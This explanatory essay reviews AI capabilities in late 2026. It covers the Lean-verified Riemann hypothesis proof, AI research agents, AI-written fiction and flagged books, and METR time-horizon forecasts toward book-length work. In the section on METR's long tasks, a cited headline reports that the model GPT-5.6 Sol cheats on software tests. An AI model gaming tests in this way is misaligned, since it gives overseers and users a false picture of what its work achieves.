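Most forecasters had expected this to take far longer. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reports that the forecast on Metaculus was 2035 a week earlier, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" about five weeks earlier. Understanding AI reports that experienced forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Their mistake suggests that people overestimated the barrier in mathematics, though they may not have overestimated it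 in other fields.

Claude worked with Alpöge, who writes that he set the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler problem and finding the right situation in which to apply them. He says Claude then far outpaced him and suggested a central step that he expects to astonish other mathematicians. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a fast horse. The result is therefore evidence of what a model can do with an expert guiding it. The main evidence for who did what is Alpöge's own account, and his employer had listed on the stock market the day before.

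The proof is better evidence on whether scarce data is a barrier. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. It has 17 million lines, about seven times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The final argument makes up only 6.6 percent of the code, and the rest builds the tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Mathlib. People had written too little formal mathematics to support the proof, so Claude and Alpöge wrote what was missing, using a checker to catch their mistakes.

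### How far others have checked the results

The proof's length matters less than it would on paper because Lean's kernel, a small core program, tests every step against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel is conventional, strictly literal software and works nothing like a language model. A passing check can still be misleading if someone has stated the theorem wrongly, altered the library underneath it or found a bug.

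The Lean and Mathlib communities checked for these problems and certified both the statement and the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement came from Mathlib, where it had been written well before the proof existed, and Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, including two that have formal proofs of their own reliability.

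The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte. Two of his checks were still running when he last updated the log on 20 November, but the communities' statement the next day covers the same checks. An error is still possible in principle, but only if several independent programs all failed to detect it.

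Anthropic researchers later worked with Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking this version on 26 November and that his tools found no errors. He has also been working with several AI models to write an account that people can follow. It is 265 pages long and still lacks proofs of some intermediate results.

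Other claims have had different amounts of checking.

| Result | Announced | Checks reported | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result on the zeta function (Anthropic) | August 2026 | Anthropic's mathematicians studied it, and a Lean version passed a standard comparison tool | These checks come from the company itself |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Mathematicians said it appeared correct | They had not fully vetted it by late November |
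| More than 700 results (OpenAI) | October 2026 | Many have Lean proofs | OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | November 2026 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it | A complete account for people, and the Clay Institute's decision |
| VP versus VNP (OpenAI and Anthropic) and the limits of matrix multiplication (OpenAI) | Late 2026 | Press reports mention formal checks | People have yet to understand the proofs fully |

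The first row comes from Anthropic, which asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and got the smaller result as a by-product. The Navier–Stokes status comes from HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning in October. The last row, on two questions about how much calculation certain problems require, comes from *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, a Romanian article on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reaction.

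The Clay Institute has not yet decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from before AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Many mathematicians accept the proof as correct but find it unsatisfactory because it lacks the explanation they expect from a colleague's paper. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that reading a paper should leave you with a deep understanding of why something is true, which he did not yet have (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof does not answer the question "why?" (The Algorithmic Bridge, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Computers confirmed the proof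 in about a day, but the explanation was still unfinished weeks later.

### Research that its original authors rejected

Results in AI research are less encouraging. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome, so the problem was not limited to Claude.

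The agents' papers therefore fell short of expert level. A program can check whether an experiment's code runs, but it can't easily check whether the experiment answers the question or whether the data support the conclusion.

Two papers are a small sample. The judges had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Developers have released stronger models since July. The study assessed agents at only one point in time, so it can't show whether progress is slowing. Agents might have been much further from acceptable work a year earlier, and nobody has repeated such judgements often enough to plot a curve like the one for chess.

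Physics falls in between. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that physicists need experiments to choose between theories that are equally sound on paper. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Experiments are a reliable check, but a single one can take years, and a model in training needs results from thousands of attempts.

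### What separates the two kinds of work

Models have gone past expert level where checking the work is quick, inexpensive, hard to game and independent of anyone's opinion, but have done worse where an expert has to read the work and judge its quality. Neither difficulty nor length explains this difference. Mathematicians had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, while the NeurIPS questions were ones that their authors could answer, and few research papers involve anything close to 17 million lines of code.

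A clear goal also helps. Before Claude began, Riemann had stated his hypothesis and others had translated it into Lean. Someone doing open-ended research has to decide what to test and which results matter. Alpöge made some of those decisions for the Riemann proof.

Skill at tasks with checkable answers may carry over to other tasks. Models that get better at finding their own mistakes in a proof, for example, might also get better at finding gaps in an argument. Understanding AI raises the possibility that this won't happen, and that models will solve the hardest math problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Developers make the fastest progress on abilities they can measure, so rapid improvement on tests is a poor guide to abilities that nobody has learned to test.

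Writing a book combines both kinds of work. A program can check whether a character's age stays consistent between chapters, but a publisher has to judge whether the character is worth reading about. In a late-November post that also reported the shortened Riemann proof, thezvi wrote that AI models remain remarkably bad at writing.

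## How close AI writing is to a publishable book

A good essay needs one clear idea and a few well-ordered paragraphs, but a novel often runs to about 100,000 words, and all of it has to fit together. If a woman is terrified of water in chapter two, she can't swim happily across a lake in chapter thirty unless something has changed her. *HoWToBench* (2026), a set of tests for machine writing, tells graders of fiction to consider whether the plot holds together, characters change for good reasons and the theme has depth. It treats structure and pacing as especially important in longer works.

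A publisher also wants a voice that lasts the whole book and a reason to choose it over other manuscripts. In non-fiction, that reason is usually something the author has discovered or worked out that readers can't easily find elsewhere. The claims also have to be true. One invented quotation can ruin a biography, while novelists are free to invent all their dialogue, so fiction and non-fiction should be assessed separately. Most of the research covers fiction.

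### Reaching the length of a book

Most of the good answers that a model imitates in post-training are short. The model learns from them both what to write and when to stop, because the end of an answer is one more token to predict. If nearly every example ends within 2,000 words, the model will give a very low probability to a 50,000-word answer.

Training on longer examples helps models write longer texts. The LongWriter method does this with artificially produced texts. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) compared how well models kept to a requested length. Most did reasonably well below about 10,000 tokens but fell short on longer requests. An exception was a LongWriter model with only eight billion parameters, which suggests that the training examples matter more than the model's size. The comparison used older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

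Newer models still miss length targets. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, asked two models to write 10,000-word stories in one go. GPT-5.6 Luna came within 20 percent of the target on 74 percent of its first attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 21 percent. Wan and Chen doubt that developers can solve this by training on ever longer examples. Good novel-length examples are scarce, and the compute needed to train on them rises with the square of their length, so an example ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much.

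Most people who want a long story from a model therefore have software request one chapter at a time. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) used this method and still had to drop several models that stopped early, repeated themselves or switched language. With a suitable model the method is reliable and very cheap, so length alone is no longer much of an obstacle. Wan and Chen paid about $1.32 for a 100,000-word story from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

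### Keeping the story straight

A model's context is the text it can take in at once. Many models can now take in a whole novel, but making good use of it is harder. Wan and Chen found this when they had a model look for contradictions in finished stories. The number it reported per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40 percent when the stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and fell again at 100,000, because the model missed more of the contradictions, not because the writing was better.

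The difficulty of writing a book also grows faster than its length, because each passage has to agree with all the others. If a story is split into 1,000-word passages, a 10,000-word story has 45 pairs of passages that could conflict, and a 100,000-word story has 4,950.

Wan and Chen's method for coping with this works as follows:

1. The model writes a premise and an outline of every chapter. The outline then stays fixed.
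2. Before each chapter, the model receives the outline and a set of notes, but not the earlier chapters. It can search or reread those if it needs to.
3. It writes the chapter, and the software rejects any draft that misses the target length by more than 20 percent.
4. It updates the notes, which record each character's situation, past events that the outline doesn't mention, and promises the story has yet to keep, such as an unexplained clue.

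They compared this with a simpler method in which the model rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. Both methods used the same 100 prompts, or 50 at the greatest length. To keep mistakes from being overlooked, they had the judging model report only contradictions that appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words, checking those words against everything before them. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words for stories by GPT-5.6 Luna.

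| Length requested (words) | Running summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The notes made no difference to short stories but helped with long ones, and the error rate stayed roughly level as the stories got longer. A novel would contain about 70 contradictions if the rest of it were as faulty as its ending. A copy editor could fix a changed eye colour in a minute, but the plot might need rewriting if the murderer was in another city at the time. Some of the contradictions the judging model flagged may not have been real.

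A model that plans a book may still not follow the plan. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company Pageshift Entertainment trained on about 6,000 public-domain novels. Software summarised each novel by scene, by chapter and as a whole, and the model learned to work in the opposite direction, from a short request to a plan and from the plan to the novelist's text. The model's first chapters scored 73 percent for how well they followed their plans, its second chapters 65 percent and the last chapters tested 51 percent. Zierstek and colleagues call this insufficient for reliable book-length writing.

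### What trained readers preferred

In an early test, *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues gave ten creative-writing experts 48 stories averaging 1,400 words. Professionals wrote 12 of the stories, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote 12 each. Three experts judged each story on 14 yes-or-no tests of qualities such as originality. The professionals' stories passed 84.7 percent of the tests, while the models' pass rates ranged from 9 percent for ChatGPT to 30 percent for Claude.

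A later study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to write up to 450 words in the style of an acclaimed author such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a separate version of ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 of these authors. Readers then chose the better of two excerpts, one human and one machine, without knowing which was which. The readers were 516 college-educated members of the public and the 28 writers, who served as experts and never judged their own work.

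The results below are odds ratios. A value of 1 means no preference, higher values favour the machine and lower values favour the human writer.

| | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, on quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Trained writers, on closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers, on quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| General readers, on closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |

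Odds ratios make preferences look larger than they are. Trained writers picked the fine-tuned model's excerpt for quality about 58 percent of the time (an odds ratio of 1.87), and general readers did so about 70 percent of the time (5.42). Even so, the trained writers had reversed their earlier verdict. The extra training and the text it produced cost a median of $81 per author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 of the writers afterwards for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* Many of those who learned that they had preferred machine prose said they could no longer trust their own judgement of good writing.

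Since $81 of training could reverse an expert preference, the model could probably already write good sentences, and its main problem was style. A developer might therefore improve prose cheaply without waiting for a much more capable model, which suggests that not every improvement needed to get from the essay to the book is expensive.

The experiment tested much less than a book requires, though. An excerpt of 450 words is less than half a percent of a novel. The instructions specified the content, so neither the models nor the human writers had to think of a story, and both imitated a voice that someone else had spent years developing. The human writers might have done better in their own voices. Chakrabarty and colleagues said that models could not yet maintain coherence, theme and plot over thousands of words without help, though they were confident that models eventually would.

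### Why so many stories resemble each other

A machine-written story may read well on its own, but the similarities become obvious after reading fifty of them. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) measured this using 10,272 short stories from published anthologies. They had a model work out a prompt that could have led to each story, then gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. With the originals, this made 61,608 stories, averaging almost 5,000 words each. Another model answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time or whether the hero's own choice settles the ending.

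A program could separate human from machine stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100 using only answers about plot and character, not style. Editing the style of the machine stories made them no harder to spot. The machine stories explained their themes too openly and tended to have tidy plots with a single thread, while the human ones had more flashbacks and more choices that were hard to call right or wrong. Each model also had its own habits, such as Claude's barely escalating events and GPT's frequent use of gossip to move the plot along. But the five models' stories varied much less than the human authors' did.

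The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because an editor had already chosen the human stories for an anthology, while the machine stories were unselected. The prompts also kept only part of what made each original unusual. Selection may explain why the human stories were better, but it doesn't easily explain why models from five companies made such similar choices.

Part of the reason is how models learn. The chess model in *Transcendence* outplayed the beginners it had learned from because the most popular move is often a good one, but in fiction the most popular choice is a cliché. Post-training can then narrow the range further. Suppose 60 of 100 readers prefer a story to end with a reconciliation and the other 40 prefer an unresolved quarrel. A grader trained on their votes scores reconciliation higher every time, so the model learns to write it almost every time.

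Training a model as an assistant also harms its fiction. Developers train assistants to be honest, clear and helpful, but Zierstek and colleagues at Pageshift argue that fiction needs characters who lie and narrators who hold things back. They checked whether first chapters ended with an important question still open. This was true of 32 percent of chapters by their own model, which they built from one with little assistant training, but fewer than 8 percent of those by GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. However, Pageshift designed the tests and has a product to promote.

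Similar phrases also turn up, even in books that sell. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for expressions of five or more words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Such expressions made up 41.6 percent of the text in self-published bestsellers with a lot of detected AI writing, 37.2 percent in those with none, and 19.1 percent in novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. Both groups of bestsellers were repetitive, and by this measure the human-written ones were much closer to the AI-heavy ones than to the prize novels. The overlap doesn't prove that anyone copied a particular book.

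### Why a grader's taste makes a poor reward

Training on checkable answers doesn't work for a novel, so developers need another source of scores. Expert readers are far too slow to provide them. At 250 words a minute, a 450-word excerpt takes about two minutes to read, and a 100,000-word novel takes almost seven hours. If training needed 10,000 attempts at a novel, one full-time reader would need more than thirty years to read them all once.

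General readers are easier to recruit, but training on their votes would push models in the wrong direction. In the 2025 experiment, they preferred the prompted models' prose, which trained writers rejected. They also hardly agreed with one another about quality, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained writers scored 0.41. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly praised text for clarity and ease of reading, while the experts wrote about voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. A developer who trains on public votes will get clearer and smoother prose, which models already produce in abundance.

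Language models can grade a novel in seconds, but their judgments of quality are doubtful. In 2023, *Art or Artifice?* tested three models as judges using its 14 tests, and their verdicts had almost no correlation with the experts'. In 2026, Zierstek and colleagues still called model judges inadequate for creative writing. Wan and Chen used one anyway, and it gave stories by GPT-5.6 Luna average scores of 9.1 to 9.3 out of 10. Those averages are higher than most editors would give unsolicited manuscripts, and they stayed in that range regardless of the stories' length or which of two chapter-by-chapter methods produced them.

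Scores so close together are also bad for training. When a grader gives sixteen drafts almost the same mark, the DeepSeek formula divides the differences between the marks by a tiny spread. This magnifies accidental differences, and the model learns from them.

Zierstek and colleagues tried to avoid the question of taste by splitting it into seven narrower questions, such as whether a character whose goal is blocked does anything about it. A model picks out the relevant facts, and fixed rules determine whether the chapter passes. On first chapters written from 360 prompts, their model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. Such tests are more consistent than asking for a mark out of ten, but a chapter could pass all seven and still be dull. A model trained on these scores might also learn to end every first chapter with an unresolved mystery, which would make the chapters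 even more alike.

### Non-fiction

A non-fiction book is in some ways easier to assemble than a novel. Its chapters usually depend less on each other, and a model can take facts from documents instead of keeping an invented world consistent. Wan and Chen mention DeepWriter, a system that already writes book-length, information-heavy non-fiction from sources it looks up.

Accuracy is harder to achieve than good prose. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), researchers asked leading models to identify which company's model had written a passage and explain their answer. The models associated Google's Gemini with clichés and invented quotations, among other features. An invented quotation is a serious fault in non-fiction, however well written the sentence around it, so someone has to check every quotation. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in a source, but deciding whether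 the source supports the author's conclusion takes judgement.

Having something new to say is harder still. Experts rejected the papers that AI agents wrote on the NeurIPS questions. Michael Rubinstein's account of the Riemann proof is probably closer to a real book, because it explains a subject of great interest that no one had explained before. But he is a specialist who directed the models' work, and he started from a proof that a computer had already confirmed. The first kind of book that models could write seems to be a textbook on a settled subject, where the facts are public and the value lies in the explanation. No one seems to have published a blind test of an AI-written textbook.

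### Books that sold and books that publishers withdrew

Readers have already bought some books that contain a lot of machine-written text. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels, released between January 2023 and March 2026, through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and matched them with Amazon sales. None of the novels disclosed whether AI was used. In a fifth of them, Pangram flagged more than 25 percent of the text. Those books accounted for 12.1 percent of sales, and on average each sold about half as many copies as a book with no flagged text. Their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful of them sold 80,431 copies and took in $643,000.

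These readers paid for the books, which is a kind of evidence that no laboratory test provides. It shows that such a book can entertain fans of a genre, but it is weak evidence of whether an editor would accept it. It also doesn't show how much of the work a person did, since someone could have written up to three-quarters of a flagged book and revised the rest. High total sales can also come from publishing many books. A romance author known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold roughly 50,000 copies, or fewer than 250 per title. By November she had told the Guardian that she had written 370 with AI since 2025, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has an interest in such stories.

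The best-known case from a major publisher is *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard. She published it herself in February 2025, and Hachette bought it after it climbed Amazon's charts, according to Rowe's *'Femgore' horror novel pulled from shelves*. The British edition came out that November and sold just under 1,900 print copies. Readers then began to suspect AI use, and the head of Pangram said his software had marked 78 percent of the text as machine-written. Hachette investigated for several weeks, withdrew the book in March 2026 and cancelled the American edition. Ballard denies using AI herself and blames someone she hired to edit the manuscript, according to Futurism's *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI*.

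If the 78 percent figure is roughly right, editors at Hachette, one of the world's largest publishers, accepted a mostly machine-written novel without realising it. That is stronger evidence of the writing's quality than sales are. But Hachette could see that the book was selling, which is a reason to acquire it whatever the prose is like, and said at the time that it had worked with Ballard to refine the text. The New York Times later found gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives in the book, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*.

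Two cases from the autumn are less clear. Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir*, published in Quebec by Boréal, dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt in October over allegations of AI use and separate claims of plagiarism. Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026) reports that he had been gathering evidence that he wrote it without AI but gave up. The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed use of AI. In November an agent stopped offering *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, after a British publisher's Pangram scan suggested AI use. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that the deals at risk included a two-book offer from Ullstein in Germany. She says she wrote the book herself and has drafts, handwritten notes and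 research to prove it (The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026)). If she is right, the scan was wrong and her novel is not evidence of how well AI writes.

| Book | Sold | Accepted by a publisher | Written by AI without human revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top AI-heavy title in the Amazon sample | 80,431 copies | Not reported | Unknown |
| Coral Hart's romances | About 50,000 copies in total | Not reported | Unknown |
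| *Shy Girl* | Just under 1,900 print copies in Britain | Yes, then withdrawn | No, people revised it |
| *C'était ça ou mourir* | Yes | Yes, but the German edition was cancelled | Allegations of AI use, no proof of unaided writing |
| *Wild Horse Country* | Not yet published | Offers reported, then unwound | The author denies any AI use |

Publishers dropped these books because of how people believed they were written, so the withdrawals don't show whether the books were good. Open use of AI has caused less trouble. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) mentions the novelists Sheila Heti and Ben Lerner, who have experimented with machine-written prose in published work, though they chose and framed that prose themselves.

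The known cases are also biased towards clumsy ones, because a machine-written book only causes a scandal if somebody notices. In the 2025 experiment, Pangram detected 97 percent of the prompted models' excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned model's. Publishers may have accepted better machine-written books that nobody has suspected, though there is no evidence of any.

### The verdict in late 2026

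thezvi wrote that models are still remarkably bad at writing, and quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had been trying to get good detective fiction out of them. She chose an obscure novel from the genre's golden age and checked that each model couldn't recite it. She then gave the model the lead-up to a scene and told it to predict what came next. She said that getting models to write prose well was very hard, but they did better when asked to predict a scene than when asked to write one, because the word "write" set off their showier habits. That fits the results from fine-tuning and from Pageshift, where a model also wrote better once its training or instructions moved it away from writing like an assistant.

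Not everyone agreed. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks said Google's new Gemini 4 Neon was great at writing, and Piper thought OpenAI's Astra was far ahead of the rest on her test. These are opinions from a few heavy users, and Piper had models do some of the judging. Still, they suggest that models now differ noticeably in how well they write, so a verdict on one company's model may not hold for another's.

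Machine prose was also still easy to recognise. *Frontier models need only one text* found that leading models, without special training, could tell AI writing from human writing about as well as specialised detectors, and could often name the company behind it. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. A recognisable style isn't necessarily bad, and plenty of great novelists have one. But millions of people have access to the same few models, and publishers want books that don't sound like everyone else's.

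There appears to be no sound test of a whole book written by a model without human help. The best experiment with expert readers used texts of no more than 450 words, Zierstek and colleagues judged the quality of first chapters only, and no human readers judged Wan and Chen's full-length stories. In a proper test, three editors might read each of 40 novels to the end, 20 written by models without help and 20 by people, and say whether they would publish it without knowing its origin. At seven hours a manuscript, the reading would take about 840 hours, which is expensive for a literary experiment but would cost far less than training a model.

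## How many more releases a book might take

Nobody has properly tested whole books written by models, so nobody can plot how quickly models are approaching a publishable one. A forecaster can still estimate indirectly how far away that is, using how often models make mistakes or how long a task they can finish.

### Mistakes across 80 passages

Suppose a book has 80 passages of a thousand words each, and an editor would accept any one of them with probability 0.95. The chance that all 80 are acceptable is 0.95⁸⁰, or 1.7 percent. For that chance to reach 50 percent, each passage has to be acceptable with probability 0.991. The share of faulty passages would have to fall nearly sixfold, from 5 percent to 0.86 percent.

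Revision could achieve this without a better first draft. If a second pass repairs 90 percent of the faulty passages, the chance of a clean book rises to 67 percent. But if it also spoils one sound passage in a hundred, the chance falls to 31 percent. The reviser also has to find the faults, and Wan and Chen's judging model missed more contradictions as stories got longer.

Publishers employ editors, so they don't expect a flawless manuscript. If this editor accepted three faulty passages, even the unrevised book would pass 43 percent of the time. Much of the apparent distance to a publishable book therefore comes from requiring that it have no faulty passages.

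The figure of 0.95 is invented, and the closest measurements are worse. The longest stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote for Wan and Chen had about 7 contradictions per 10,000 words, even with structured notes. At that rate, a book of 80,000 words would have 58. If contradictions occur at random, the average would have to fall 83-fold, to 0.7 per book, for an even chance that a book has none. If an editor would tolerate three, an even chance of staying within that limit would require a 16-fold cut.

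Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving software work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that each further nine takes about the same amount of work. The table shows how many more nines the imaginary book needs, counting each tenfold cut in faults as one.

| Chance of a clean book | Reliability needed per passage | Cut in faults from 5% | Extra nines |
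|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.2% | 1.8-fold | 0.2 |
| 50% | 99.1% | 5.8-fold | 0.8 |
| 90% | 99.87% | 38-fold | 1.6 |
| 99% | 99.987% | about 400-fold | 2.6 |

Karpathy's rule that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work makes the step from essay to book look smaller than the difference in length suggests. If an essay is one passage, a book of 80 passages needs a fault rate about 80 times lower to have the same chance of being clean. That is 1.9 nines, and doubling the book's length adds only 0.3. But users would notice each nine less than the one before, because the first removes 90 faults from every hundred passages, the second removes 9 and the third removes about 1. The rule comes from Karpathy's experience with self-driving cars, and nobody has shown that it holds for prose.

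These calculations assume that faults are independent, so that a mistake in one passage doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. Real faults cluster, which can leave more books free of them. If 5 percent of books were bad throughout and the rest were perfect, the fault rate per passage would still be 5 percent, but 95 percent of books would be clean.

A reviser who works passage by passage won't catch a flawed plot. If the detective solves the case with something she couldn't have known, the book fails even though every passage may read well. If 30 percent of a model's plots fail like this, the 67 percent chance after revision falls to 47 percent, and even perfect passages would raise it only to 70 percent.

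A publisher can reject a bad manuscript and ask for another, whereas a self-driving car can't undo a crash. If 1.7 percent of attempts produce a clean book, it would take about 60 attempts on average to get one. Generating all 60 would cost about $80 at roughly the price Wan and Chen paid per story, but reading them would take some 420 hours.

Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a model always fails at writing a good novel, sixty attempts won't produce one.

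### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR wrote that AI agents often struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the single steps. It therefore measures how long a task can get before a model starts to fail:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark.
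2. It pays skilled people to do most of them and records how long the successful ones take. It estimates the times for the remaining tasks.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the agent's chance of success is 50 percent, or 80 percent.

David Rein of METR described some example tasks in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. One of the easiest is to pick which of several files is likely to contain a password. GPT-2 could do this, and it takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the hardest tasks is to repair a neural network after someone has scrambled part of it, which takes an engineer about eight hours.

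METR combines several people's times using the geometric mean, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. If three people take 1, 2 and 16 hours, the ordinary average is 6.3 hours and the geometric mean is 3.2.

The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. A 16-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, not the time the model works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

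The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists some of the results in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3.5 could do tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 could do tasks of 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every 4.7 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6.

### From 16 hours to 1,000

In the summer of 2026, the longest horizon on METR's chart was Claude Mythos Preview's, at 16 hours or more for 50 percent success. If a book takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, getting there from 16 hours takes six doublings. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts the same model's horizon at 4 hours for 80 percent success, which leaves eight doublings, or slightly more if the true figure is nearer 3 hours.

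The doubling time depends on which years one counts. When it revised its task suite in January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024. Rein gave about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and press coverage in November used four months.

| Time per doubling | Wait for 50% success (six doublings) | Wait for 80% success (eight doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.5 years | 1.9 years |
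| 4 months | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 7 months | 3.5 years | 4.7 years |

The wait starts in spring 2026, when METR measured Mythos Preview, so the dates run from autumn 2027 to the end of 2030.

Progress has so far been faster than the seven-month rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, notes that this rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May. The faster rate may not last, though. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of developers' compute. If three of the six doublings took 89 days each and the other three took seven months each, the wait would be about 2.5 years.

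If a book took 2,000 hours instead of the assumed 1,000, the model would need only one more doubling. Whether a book is a single task matters more. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A collection of unrelated essays could be divided in much the same way, while a novel is closer to METR's example of a long task, debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes new problems. A textbook falls somewhere between. If the longest part that people couldn't usefully divide among themselves takes 200 hours, the model needs fewer than four doublings, or about 15 months at four months each.

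Counting mistakes gives a similar answer if the fault rate halves each time the horizon doubles, as it would if a model had a constant risk of error per hour of work. GPT-5.6 Luna's stories needed an 83-fold cut in their fault rate, which would take 6.4 doublings. The two estimates agree partly by luck, because the 1,000 hours is a guess and nobody has checked whether contradictions in fiction fall as software horizons rise.

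### Too few long tasks

METR's tests have the same ceiling problem as other benchmarks. In January, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had measured how long humans take on only five of those. By the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the expanded suite was already nearly saturated. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR calls its measurements above that length unreliable.

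The margins of error are wide even below 16 hours. Lee reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is almost four doublings above the lower end, or 15 months of progress if each doubling takes four months.

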